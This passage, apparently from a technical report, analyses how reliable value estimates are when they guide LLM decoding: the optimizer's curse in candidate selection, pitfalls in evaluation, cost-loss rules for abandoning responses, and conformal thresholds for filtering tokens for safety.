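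On ten maths problems from MATH-500, Golowich and colleagues made a process reward model's scores more or less extreme. The more extreme scores often gave a larger measured error but higher accuracy. They suspect that extreme scores remove incorrect partial solutions more effectively but also lose some kinds of correct solution. Likewise, the estimates of 0.90 and 0.10 above increased success but distorted the proportions. A developer who needs only one correct answer may therefore prefer estimates that are too extreme.

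Zhu and Lu analyse a third remedy, which corrects complete responses. The system can use numbers it has already computed to calculate how much inconsistency between its estimates has favoured each response. It generates a series of guided responses and accepts or rejects each one to offset this bias. When each step is a sentence or longer, the system can only approximate these numbers from samples, but the method allows for this.

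### Guidance by the model's own confidence

*Martingale Foresight Sampling* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) also uses the mathematics of martingales, but it does not estimate reward. The method simulates several short continuations of each candidate step and records the probability the model gives each one. It favours steps after which this probability rises, drops candidates that fall too far behind, and returns to ordinary generation when no candidate improves. It then chooses the final answer by a vote among the surviving responses.

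With Llama 3.1 8B, the system averaged 60.2% accuracy on six reasoning benchmarks, compared with 59.5% for the best earlier method and 44.9% for ordinary generation. It used 32% less computation than the earlier method, but about 33 times as much as ordinary generation. The voting may account for some of the gain over ordinary generation.

In theory, the method aims for responses in which confidence is expected to rise. But Li and colleagues measured a negative average change even for correct solutions (−0.46, against −1.03 for incorrect ones). The measure still separated the two groups. A model can also be confident in a wrong answer, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that poor calibration can worsen the method's choices.

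### Why small average errors do not guarantee good guidance

An estimator with a small average error can still guide generation poorly. Rohatgi and colleagues construct examples of this for three common kinds of average.

Relative error averaged over the base model's own prefixes can be tiny even when the estimates are too poor to guide decoding. Suppose a response has 40 binary tokens and can earn a substantial reward only if its first 20 are all 0. The base model writes such an opening about once in a million responses. The estimator is exact for the first half but doesn't indicate which second half earns the reward. Its average error is about one in a million. Guidance with exact estimates would always produce the opening of zeros, and would produce the rewarded response half the time. No decoding method could find that response reliably from the flawed estimates alone.

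Brier scores measured on unguided text have the same weakness. Suppose 2% of a prompt's unguided prefixes have a value of 0.80 and the rest have a value of 0.01. Exact guidance reaches the 0.80 prefixes 62% of the time. If the estimates for those prefixes are wrong by 0.30, the errors add only 0.0018 to the Brier score on unguided text, compared with 0.056 on guided text.

The second kind is absolute error, the difference between the estimate and the true value. If only one of all possible 40-token responses is correct, an estimator that gives 0 throughout the first half is never off by more than one in a million. But it provides no guidance there, and finding the right opening takes around a million attempts. More realistically, two siblings on a very hard problem might have values of 0.002 and 0.001. Giving both 0.0015 adds only 0.00000025 to the expected Brier score but removes all guidance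 at that step.

Adding a small constant to every estimate can fix the problem if every error is small compared with the prompt's success rate. For a prompt that the model solves 2% of the time, errors of at most 0.002 are at most 10% of that rate. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that adding 0.002 to every estimate then makes them good enough for a weaker guarantee for VGB, described below. The addition weakens guidance slightly, but it prevents the system from discarding a good prefix whose estimate is close to zero.

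The third kind is the mean squared error of soft values, which can be small on both unguided and ideally guided text while guidance still fails. In the counterexample, the estimator gives wrong turnings the same score as the correct path, so a system that relies on the estimates cannot distinguish them. An ideally guided response almost never takes the wrong turnings, so the errors barely affect the average. With 20 binary tokens, the system would produce some responses over 100,000 times too rarely, and those responses would make up at least a quarter of the ideal distribution.

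The Brier score has both of the first two weaknesses, because estimation errors contribute to it as squared absolute errors averaged over unguided prefixes. A perfect estimator still has the best expected score, but scoring close to it does not show that guidance will work.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove a guarantee for VGB when, at each position, the averages of estimate/value and value/estimate over ideally guided prefixes are both close to 1. VGB then gives most ideal responses a reasonable chance of appearing, though not necessarily in the right proportions. The number of moves proven sufficient grows as H⁵.

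A short derivation shows that, for a 0-or-1 reward, this condition can be checked without running guidance. The first average equals the mean estimate on unguided prefixes divided by the prompt's success rate, so it checks for overall bias. The second can be computed from the prefixes of successful unguided responses, because these are the prefixes that ideal guidance would produce. The analyst can estimate each prefix's value with new rollouts, divide it by the original estimate, and average the results. The original grades can't serve as the values because every response in this group succeeded, so the grades are all 1.

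Ordinary token-by-token guidance also requires a check on siblings, which are possible next steps from the same prefix. The analyst can compare the ratio of two siblings' estimates with the ratio of their success rates in rollouts. If the siblings have values of 0.6 and 0.3, running 32 rollouts from each separates them by about 2.5 standard errors. If they are single tokens with values of 0.516 and 0.484, separating them by even two standard errors takes about 2,000 rollouts from each. This check is therefore practical for whole reasoning steps and for the few tokens that change the value sharply, but seldom for an ordinary token.

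## What happens to reliability when decoding keeps the highest-scoring candidates?

When a system scores eight partial responses and keeps only the highest-scoring one, the winning estimate is usually too high, even if the estimator is right on average across all eight. This happens because a response is more likely to win if its score is an overestimate. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper.

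In the paper's simplest example, three options are all worth exactly 0, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so anyone who trusts it will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. With 30 such options, the average disappointment is about 2, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ, because the option with the highest estimate is then often the best one. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives an average of 0.54 for three options whose true values are 1 apart, and 0.07 when they are 3 apart.

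### The size of the overestimate

For partial responses, the size follows from a short derivation. Suppose the candidates for one prompt have normally distributed true values with mean m and standard deviation τ, and the estimates have independent normal errors with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The estimates then have a standard deviation of √(τ² + σ²). The highest of N estimates exceeds m by that amount times M, the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. On average, a fraction σ²/(τ² + σ²) of an estimate's distance from m is error, and the rest is a real difference in value. This gives

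- overestimate = σ²/√(τ² + σ²) × M
- true gain = τ²/√(τ² + σ²) × M

The true gain is how much better the chosen candidate is than one picked at random. For eight candidates, M is 1.42. The table uses τ = 0.1 and an error that shrinks as the response gets longer.

| Point in the response | σ | Overestimate | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Midway | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
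| Late | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

If candidates' true values average 0.50, the highest of eight early estimates averages 0.82, but the true value of the candidate it selects averages only 0.56. Late in the response, the highest estimate averages 0.66 and the selected candidate's true value averages 0.63, so the overestimate shrinks from 0.26 to 0.03. Choosing from 64 early candidates instead of eight raises the overestimate from 0.26 to 0.42, but raises the gain in true value over the average candidate only from 0.06 to 0.10.

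Estimates based on rollouts have the same problem. If eight candidates all have a true value of 0.5 and the system runs eight rollouts from each, the highest observed success rate averages about 0.75. Checking the winner therefore requires new rollouts.

### Shrinking estimates towards the prompt's average

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the decision-maker would have expected without it. For text, this means moving each estimate towards the average for its prompt:

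adjusted estimate = m + τ²/(τ² + σ²) × (estimate − m)

This correction, which statisticians call shrinkage, moves each estimate toward the average. In the example, an early estimate keeps 20% of its distance from the average, a midway estimate keeps 50% and a late estimate keeps 80%. The winning candidate's early estimate falls from 0.82 to 0.56, which is correct on average.

Shrinkage does not change which candidate ranks highest if all the candidates have equally large errors, but it can change the choice between prefixes of different lengths. An early estimate of 0.80 shrinks to 0.56, while a late estimate of 0.62 shrinks only to 0.60, so the late prefix is the better choice.

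Best-first search compares partial responses of different lengths, because it always extends the one with the highest score. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, found that best-first search solved 46.0% of problems, compared with 71.9% for beam search, which compares partial responses with the same number of steps. Best-first search also finished fewer responses, perhaps because inflated early scores made it return repeatedly to short partial responses.

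An analyst can estimate the shrinkage factor without knowing τ and σ. It is the slope in a regression of rollout success rates on reward estimates, after subtracting each prompt's average from both. The regression should use candidates from before any selection and fit a separate slope for each lead time.

### When a reliable estimate stays reliable

The optimizer's curse affects estimators whose errors average zero for any given true value. Reliability is a different property, because it requires the true values to average 0.7 among candidates with an estimate of 0.7. A reliable estimate stays reliable after selection under two conditions:

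1. The candidates for a prompt are independent, so one candidate's estimate carries no extra information about another's value.
2. The estimates are reliable within each prompt, not just across all prompts together.

Given all eight estimates, each candidate's expected value is then equal to its own estimate. The system chooses based only on those estimates, so its choice can't introduce a bias.

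The second condition often fails. In this invented example, half the prompts are easy and half are hard, and each row covers half the candidates for one kind of prompt.

| Prompt | Forecast | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Easy | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Hard | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Hard | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Forecasts of 0.70 are right on average because the true values, 0.90 on easy prompts and 0.50 on hard ones, average 0.70. A reliability diagram would look perfect. If the system keeps the higher-scoring of two candidates, the kept candidate on an easy prompt has a forecast of 0.70 only when both candidates receive it, which happens 25% of the time, compared with 75% on hard prompts. Kept candidates with a forecast of 0.70 then have an average true value of 0.60. With eight candidates per prompt, nearly all the kept candidates with that forecast come from hard prompts, and the average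 falls to about 0.50.

Ordinary recalibration across all prompts does not prevent this. If the prompts' averages in the earlier normal example also varied, with a standard deviation of 0.2, a pooled regression would keep 56% of an early estimate's distance from the overall average, because much of that distance would reflect real differences between prompts. The recalibrated estimates would be reliable overall, but the winning early estimates would still be 0.11 too high on average, because only 20% of the differences between candidates for the same prompt should be kept.

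In beam search, candidates may also share text. If two candidates share a first half that contains a mistake, and the estimator misses it, both estimates will be too high. The estimates must then also be reliable among candidates that share any given prefix.

*Lost in the Funnel* (2026) studied a production system that ranks items for an auction. Expected calibration error rose four- to fivefold between the model's output and the auction, although the model had not changed. A correction applied just before the auction cut the error by 60% to 71%. The paper concludes that only a correction fitted to the selected cases removes selection bias, and that this correction needs refitting whenever the selection changes. Shrinking estimates towards the prompt's average could prevent part of the bias in advance, because it uses information that a correction based on the score alone does not use.

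### When does more search make the result worse?

A candidate with an inflated estimate can still be a good choice. In the normal example, the true gain is positive and grows with the number of candidates, however noisy the estimates are.

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion from a similar model. They assume one correct candidate among n, with a quality advantage of Δ over the others, and equal, independent errors. The best-scoring incorrect candidate gains about σ√(2 log(n − 1)) from the selection. They predict that search stops helping when this bonus exceeds Δ, which happens at about

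n = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²)

This threshold is about 8 candidates when Δ is twice σ and 91 when it is three times σ. Beyond it, the top score becomes misleading, but search is still better than no search. The highest-scoring candidate is still correct more often than a random pick, which would succeed only once in n attempts.

Search does real harm only if the estimator overrates bad candidates. Suppose 1% of candidates are dead ends that the estimator scores at 0.95, while the rest have correct estimates, half at 0.8 and half at 0.4. Keeping the best of eight raises the success rate from 59% to 74%, but keeping the best of 64 lowers it to 42%, because the larger pool contains a dead end almost half the time. On unselected text, these errors would add only 0.009 to the expected Brier score.

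Experiments by Dalal and colleagues, who widened a beam search from one path to four on 5,975 reasoning questions, fit this account. When a process reward model scored the paths, accuracy rose for all three language models tested, from 42.3% to 51.2% in the best case. When the paths were scored by perplexity, a measure of how predictable the text is to the model that generated it, accuracy stayed flat for one model and fell by 5.4 and 3.9 percentage points for the other two. These falls are only about 1.5 and 1.2 standard errors, if we treat the two widths as independent measurements. Scoring by perplexity also favors fluent text whether or not it is correct, so its errors are probably not purely random.

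### Measurements of search on maths problems

Cinquin and colleagues compared several kinds of search on 23 sets of maths problems, using a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and its matching process reward model. Choosing the best of eight complete responses by their final scores solved 72.7% of problems. No search method did significantly better, although searching generated far more text. At least one of the eight responses was correct for 79.8% of problems, so for about 7% of problems the highest-scoring response was wrong even though another was correct. The reward model's scores correlated with correctness at about 0.5 near the end of a response and 0.37 ten steps earlier.

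Keeping the best of 20 possible next steps gave an accuracy of 71.2%, no better than the 71.6% from keeping the best of six. Under the normal model, the true gain at each step should have been almost 50% larger with 20 candidates. Either the extra candidates were too similar or the highest scores were misleading.

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, also examined the discarded candidates. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished response is correct. On competition problems, beam search guided by a value model had higher coverage than independent sampling when each method produced one response. Independent sampling overtook it at four responses and led by about 20 percentage points at 32. Coverage favours independent sampling because beam search responses often share their early steps and so provide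 fewer separate attempts.

To find out why searches failed, they ran rollouts from every candidate at each selection. In 77% to 89% of failed searches, there was a step where at least one candidate could still reach the right answer, but the system kept none that could. The threshold for counting a candidate as able to reach the right answer was low. On the competition problems, only one of its 16 rollouts had to succeed, so a candidate with just a 5% chance of success would qualify more than half the time.

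Such mistakes accumulate because the search does not return to a discarded prefix. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) analyses this for a search that keeps one prefix at a time. If each step carried a 3% risk of discarding every prefix that could still succeed, only 54% of searches would still have such a prefix after 20 steps. Keeping several prefixes reduces the risk, but less so when they are near-copies with the same errors.

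The paper's method, maximin search, therefore subtracts a penalty for similarity from the total score of the prefixes it keeps. The penalty is 2B for two identical prefixes and 1.41B for two unrelated ones, where B reflects how large the scoring errors may be. An unrelated prefix can thus replace a copy if its score is less than 0.59B lower. On MATH-500, maximin search beat ordinary beam search in all four comparisons, by 0.6 to 4.4 percentage points. The paper's headline improvement of 17% to 35% comes mostly from two sets of 30 problems each, where solving one more problem makes a large relative difference.

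### Forecasts that change their own event

Repeated selection also gives the estimator unfamiliar text to score. If a system keeps the best of eight candidates at each of ten steps, every step in the result ranks in the top eighth. The base model would write such a response by chance about once in a billion attempts. Training data from unguided responses will contain almost no similar examples, so the estimator's errors on these responses may be quite different from those measured in training.

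Guidance also changes the event that the estimate predicts, because the search keeps selecting among later steps instead of letting the base model finish alone. Business forecasts, unlike weather forecasts, can also affect the outcomes they predict. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) mention earlier marketing research in *Forecaster's Dilemma* on forecasts that influence which products a company develops or advertises.

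The two effects can offset each other. In the example above, the winning early estimate averaged 0.82, although the base model would succeed only 56% of the time. If later guidance raised the success rate to 82%, the estimates would match the guided outcomes, and an analyst would conclude that the estimator was reliable. With a weaker search later in the response, the success rate would fall below the estimates and reveal the error.

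Developers could instead train the estimator to predict success under guided decoding. But using the new estimator would change which candidates decoding keeps, and therefore the success rates it was trained to predict. Developers would then need to collect new guided responses and check the estimator again.

### Which responses to check

Selecting cases by their outcomes can make a bad forecast look better than a good one. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. They simulated 10,000 observations, each the sum of a predictable part and a larger unpredictable part. One forecaster reported the predictable part exactly, while an "extremist" added 2.5 to it. Over all observations, the first forecaster's mean squared error was 0.67 and the extremist's was 6.96. On the highest 5%, the extremist's error was lower, at 1.61 against 2.12. The unpredictable part is usually positive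 in very high observations, so even the best possible forecast tends to be too low for them.

The same thing happens if a company stores only responses that passed the final check. Suppose half of all responses have a true value of 0.7 and half have 0.3, and an estimator gives exactly those values. Its Brier score is 0.21, compared with 0.50 for always forecasting success. Among the stored successes, always forecasting success gets a perfect score of 0, while the correct estimator still scores 0.21.

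A similar objection applies to case studies of failed searches. Dalal and colleagues examined 25 questions that a single response answered correctly but a wider search got wrong, and found that the search's answers consistently scored higher than the single responses. But a search selects for high scores, so its answers would probably also score higher on the questions it got right.

Grouping responses by forecast instead of by outcome avoids these problems. If the reward is numerical, an analyst who cares mainly about rewards above 0.7 can keep all the responses and calculate the continuous ranked probability score using only thresholds above 0.7. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, a score of this kind again ranked the extremist last.

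Verifying a system that selects candidates therefore requires two samples. The first includes every candidate at each selection, kept or discarded, and the base model finishes each one in new rollouts. Comparing the average error of kept and discarded candidates at each lead time shows how much selection inflates the estimates. The second sample consists of complete runs of the guided system and is used to measure how well the estimates predict what users will receive.

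The rollouts need not cover every discarded candidate. With 500 prompts, 5 selections per response, 8 candidates per selection and 8 rollouts per candidate, checking every candidate takes 160,000 rollouts. Checking only the kept candidate and one randomly chosen discarded candidate at each selection takes 40,000. The analyst then gives each sampled discarded candidate a weight of seven, because it represents all seven discarded at that selection.

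## When does an estimate justify abandoning a response?

An error shared by all the candidates does not change which one ranks highest, but it can cause mistakes about which responses to abandon. That decision compares a single estimate with a fixed threshold. Suppose a success is worth 1 and the compute needed to finish a response is worth 0.45 on the same scale. A response with a true value of 0.35 is not worth finishing, but a system that estimated its value at 0.55 would continue it.

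### The cost-loss model

Meteorologists study such choices with the cost-loss model. A fruit grower can spend C to protect a crop from frost, or risk losing L if frost comes. Protecting the crop saves money on average if the probability of frost is greater than C/L. For a half-written response, finishing corresponds to protecting the crop, and L is the value of the success that the system would miss by stopping. With C = 0.45 and L = 1, the system should finish any response whose chance of success is above 0.45.

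Researchers at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) explored this model in the late 1990s because many users found the standard scores hard to understand, as ECMWF's *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts* recounts. Richardson (2000), in *Skill and relative economic value of the ECMWF ensemble prediction system*, applied it to the centre's forecasts, and *Forecast verification* cites that paper for a measure called relative economic value:

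relative value = (gain with the forecasts − gain with the best fixed rule) / (gain with perfect knowledge − gain with the best fixed rule)

The fixed rule is to finish every response or none, whichever gains more. If the relative value is below 0, ECMWF's *Decisions decisions* advises users to follow the fixed rule instead of the forecasts.

In the earlier example of 100 half-written responses, the groups with forecasts of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 had success rates of 0.70, 0.40 and 0.10. The results below assume a cost of 0.45 per finished response.

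| Basis for the decision | Finished | Successes | Cost | Net gain | Relative value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish everything | 100 | 46 | 45 | 1 | 0 |
| Raw forecasts | 80 | 44 | 36 | 8 | 0.29 |
| Recalibrated forecasts | 40 | 28 | 18 | 10 | 0.37 |
| Perfect knowledge | 46 | 46 | 20.7 | 25.3 | 1 |

The raw forecasts lose 2 because they put the middle group at 0.5, just above the cost, when only 40% of it succeeds.

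The best source of forecasts depends on the cost. The next table adds the earlier forecast that does not use the response. For each prompt, this forecast is the prompt's usual success rate, which is 0.70 for half the prompts and 0.22 for the rest.

| Cost of finishing | Raw forecasts | Recalibrated forecasts | Prompt's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
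| 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| 0.80 | −0.43 | 0 | 0 |

Recalibration changes the decision only when the cost lies between a raw forecast and its corrected value. At a cost of 0.80, the raw forecasts have negative value, because the system finishes 40 responses at a net loss of 4. The prompts' success rates have a slightly better Brier score than the recalibrated forecasts (0.191 against 0.198), but they have no value at a cost of 0.15, because both rates (0.70 and 0.22) are above that cost and the system finishes every response. Analysts therefore usually plot relative value against the cost-loss ratio instead of reporting a single number.

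### Quitting when the value falls too low

*Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that checks its estimate at every token and abandons a response as soon as the estimate falls below a fallback reward r. The fallback reward is what the system gains by stopping, for example by passing the question to a person or a stronger model. The aim is to maximise the average reward, with each abandoned response counted as r.

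With exact values, this rule provably earns at least as much as never stopping or as deciding from the question alone. It also does at least as well as deciding at a fixed later token, provided that no response whose value falls below r would recover by then. The strongest theorem, that no other policy is better, assumes a base model that always writes a response with the highest possible reward. The value of such a model's response never changes during generation, so waiting provides no new information.

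Another of their results limits the gain for real models. The value is at least r until the token that first takes it below r, so the shortfall is at most the change that token causes. If no token changes the value by more than 0.02, and the system abandons half of all responses partway through, the average reward rises by at most 0.01. The main benefit is then the saved computation, which the objective does not count.

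Davidov and colleagues trained a two-layer probe to estimate a response's value from the model's internal states, using the outcomes of complete responses as training data. They set the threshold on this estimate so that a chosen share of responses would be abandoned, then measured the accuracy of the rest. On olympiad-level problems, the small model Phi-3 normally answers 16% correctly. When 90% of its responses were abandoned, 64% of the rest were correct, compared with 34% for the best method that decided from the question or at token 100. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 43% to 91%, compared with 75% for the best alternative.

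These percentages leave out the abandoned responses that would have been correct. Phi-3 would have solved about 16 of every 100 olympiad problems if it had finished every response, but it finished only 10, of which about 6 were correct. On school maths problems, abandoning 10% of responses raised accuracy from 87% or 88% to 92%, which implies that four or five of every ten abandoned responses would have been correct. Abandoning them is worthwhile only if the fallback is strong.

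On average, the system stopped in the first half of the response. But the study did not include a method that judges the finished response, so we can't tell how much accuracy was lost by stopping early.

Davidov and colleagues chose each threshold to abandon a set share of responses, so only the ranking of the estimates mattered, and squaring every estimate left the results unchanged. If a developer instead knows r, perhaps because a stronger model solves 30% of such problems, the estimates must be reliable at the point where a response is abandoned. Davidov and colleagues found some miscalibration at that point for both models on both sets of problems.

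### The value of waiting

The system can write one more step before deciding whether to abandon a response, which is worthwhile if the next estimate will be based on much more information. Comparing the response's current value with the compute needed to finish it leaves out this option.

In the 100-response example, a system using the recalibrated forecasts abandons the middle group of 40 responses, because their success rate of 0.40 is below the cost of 0.45 to finish each one. Suppose the next reasoning step accounts for 0.05 of that cost and shows that 20 of the 40 have a 0.70 chance of success and the other 20 have a 0.10 chance. Writing the step for all 40 costs 2, and finishing the better 20 costs another 8. Of those 20, 14 succeed, so the total net gain rises by 4, from 10 to 14. If the system had to write half of the remaining text to get the same information, the net gain would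 rise by only 0.5.

The exact rule comes from working backwards from the end of the response, a standard method for what mathematicians call optimal stopping:

worth of a prefix = max(0, expected worth of the next prefix − cost of the next step)

A finished response is worth its reward, and the system stops when continuing is worth less than 0, or less than r if stopping earns a fallback reward r. In the example, one more step is worthwhile if it has more than a one-in-six chance of leading to a value of 0.70 instead of 0.10. The current value must therefore be above 0.20, which is less than half the simple threshold of 0.45.

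Davidov and colleagues call this advantage the "option value of waiting", which is why a fixed later check can sometimes beat their rule. An analyst could estimate it by grouping prefixes of past unguided responses by position and reward estimate, then checking how far the next estimates moved. If the estimates' skill within prompts barely improves over the next few hundred tokens, waiting that long only uses more compute.

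### Wasted computation and lost responses

An early overestimate wastes computation, but a later estimate can limit the loss. Suppose finishing a response takes computation worth 0.45 units of reward, and the response has a true value of 0.30 but an estimate of 0.50. The system continues because the estimate exceeds 0.45. If the next step uses computation worth 0.05 and the estimate is then correct, the system stops and loses only that 0.05. If the estimate stays too high to the end, the average loss is 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15.

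If the system abandons a response with a true value of 0.60 because it estimated the value at 0.40, it gives up an expected gain of 0.15. No later estimate can correct the error, because the response is never finished.

Frequent checks make it more likely that an estimation error will end a response whose true value is above the threshold. Suppose the true value stays at 0.50, the threshold is 0.40, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05. A single check has about a 2% chance of ending the response, but 40 checks have a 60% chance. Real errors are usually correlated from one step to the next, which lowers the 60% figure. Even so, the lowest of many estimates tends to be too low, just as the highest-scoring candidate's estimate tends to be too high.

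Davidov and colleagues tested their rule's tolerance by adding random noise to the estimates. When the noise was as large as the normal spread in responses' lowest estimates, accuracy on school maths fell by only 1% to 2%. With twice as much noise, it fell by 7% to 9%. Accuracy on the olympiad problems was more sensitive to noise.

Underestimates are also harder to notice, because an abandoned response never gets a grade. A developer can measure them by letting a random sample of abandoned responses finish. If 3,000 of 10,000 responses fall below the threshold, finishing 5% of those 3,000 gives 150 outcomes, enough to estimate a success rate of 0.40 with a standard error of 0.04.

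### Filtering tokens for safety

In *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) apply a threshold to individual tokens instead of whole responses. A prefix's value is the probability that the finished response will be safe. The system draws a token from the base model and keeps it if the new prefix's estimated value is at least the threshold, c. If not, it draws up to 39 more candidates and keeps the first that passes, or the one with the highest estimate if none does.

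Unlike reweighting, this method leaves a response unchanged if every token passes. The main risk is a false intervention, which changes a response that would have been safe anyway. With exact values, Einbinder and colleagues prove that the share of safe responses affected is at most

c/(1 − c) × average of (1 − p)/p

where p is the base model's chance of a safe response to each prompt, and the average is over safe responses. For a prompt with p = 0.9, the odds of an unsafe response start at 1 to 9. For the value to fall below 0.3, the odds must rise above 7 to 3, which is 21 times as high. Among responses that end safely, these odds form a martingale. A martingale that is never negative has at most a 1 in 21 chance of reaching 21 times its starting level, so the filter affects at most about 5% of the safe responses.

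The same bound applies to abandoning maths responses, with success in place of safety. But for a prompt with a 0.46 chance of success and a threshold of 0.45, the bound is 96%, so it offers almost no protection against abandoning responses that would have succeeded.

Learned estimates may not satisfy the martingale property, so Einbinder and colleagues set c from data using conformal risk control. They record the lowest estimate in each of several hundred safe responses, then choose c so that at most a fraction α of these minimums fall below it, with a small allowance for sample size. For new prompts from the same source, the chance of a false intervention is then at most α, even if the estimator is poor. However, a poor estimator results in a lower threshold, which makes the filter less effective.

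The measured rate of false interventions stayed close to α on all three data sets. The table shows results for HH-RLHF, a set of prompts about helpful and harmless behaviour. The base model's responses to these prompts were harmless 84% of the time.

| α | Unchanged | Harmless | Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83% | 83.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.25 | 64% | 89.5% | 47.5% |
| 0.45 | 44% | 93.5% | 45.0% |
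| 0.65 | 31% | 96.0% | 43.0% |
| 0.85 | 13% | 96.0% | 42.0% |

At α = 0.05, the filter changed 17% of responses without making them safer overall. False interventions can explain only about 4 percentage points of this, so the other 13 must come from responses that would have been unsafe, and these make up most of the unsafe responses. The filter apparently detected them but often replaced them with other unsafe responses. This can happen because a low threshold requires only a modest chance of a safe ending. Safety clearly improved only with a much larger allowance for false interventions.

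The guarantee also depends on the safety labels, which came from a Llama model. The researchers agreed with its labels on 91% of 280 test cases. Because the guarantee holds only on average across prompts, false interventions could still be common on one topic, such as medical questions.

A system that abandons maths responses could choose its threshold in the same way, from the lowest estimate in each successful response. This would limit the share of successful responses it discards and account for repeated checks. It would not show whether the computation saved justifies losing those responses.

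### Thresholds that vary with lead time

A constant threshold is rarely the best choice, because the compute penalty for finishing a response falls as the response grows. If every token carries the same penalty and finishing carries a penalty of 0.45 at the halfway point, that penalty is only 0.045 when 95% of the response is written. A response with a value of 0.10 is therefore worth finishing at 95% but not at the halfway point. Davidov and colleagues make a similar point about questions that the model has nearly solved, and leave variable thresholds to future work.

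The value of waiting instead lowers the threshold before an informative step. In the example, the threshold is 0.20 before the step that separates good responses from bad ones. If there is nothing more to learn after that step, the threshold rises to 0.40, the remaining cost, and then falls towards zero as the response nears its end. If tokens cost nothing and stopping earns a fixed fallback reward r, the threshold tends to rise towards r because less is left to learn.

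Some decoding methods already vary their thresholds. Einbinder and colleagues tested a version of one such method, CARDS, in which the score at which a token is always accepted rises linearly with its position. Their own filter, which uses a constant threshold, produced responses closer to the base model's. The two methods also accept tokens differently, so this result does not show which kind of threshold is better.

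If the system replaces an abandoned response with a new attempt, the benefit of stopping also depends on how often the model solves the prompt. An estimate of 0.60 may justify starting again on a prompt the model solves 90% of the time, but not on one it solves 10% of the time.

Correcting the estimates without changing the threshold can make the results worse. In the example, the raw forecast of 0.5 is above the threshold of 0.45, so the middle group keeps running past the halfway point. If the next estimates are accurate, the system then abandons the 20 bad responses, for a net gain of 14. The recalibrated forecast of 0.40 is below the threshold, so the system stops all 40 responses and gains only 10. The overestimate happens to compensate for a threshold that ignores the value of waiting, so a developer who corrects the estimates should also correct the threshold.
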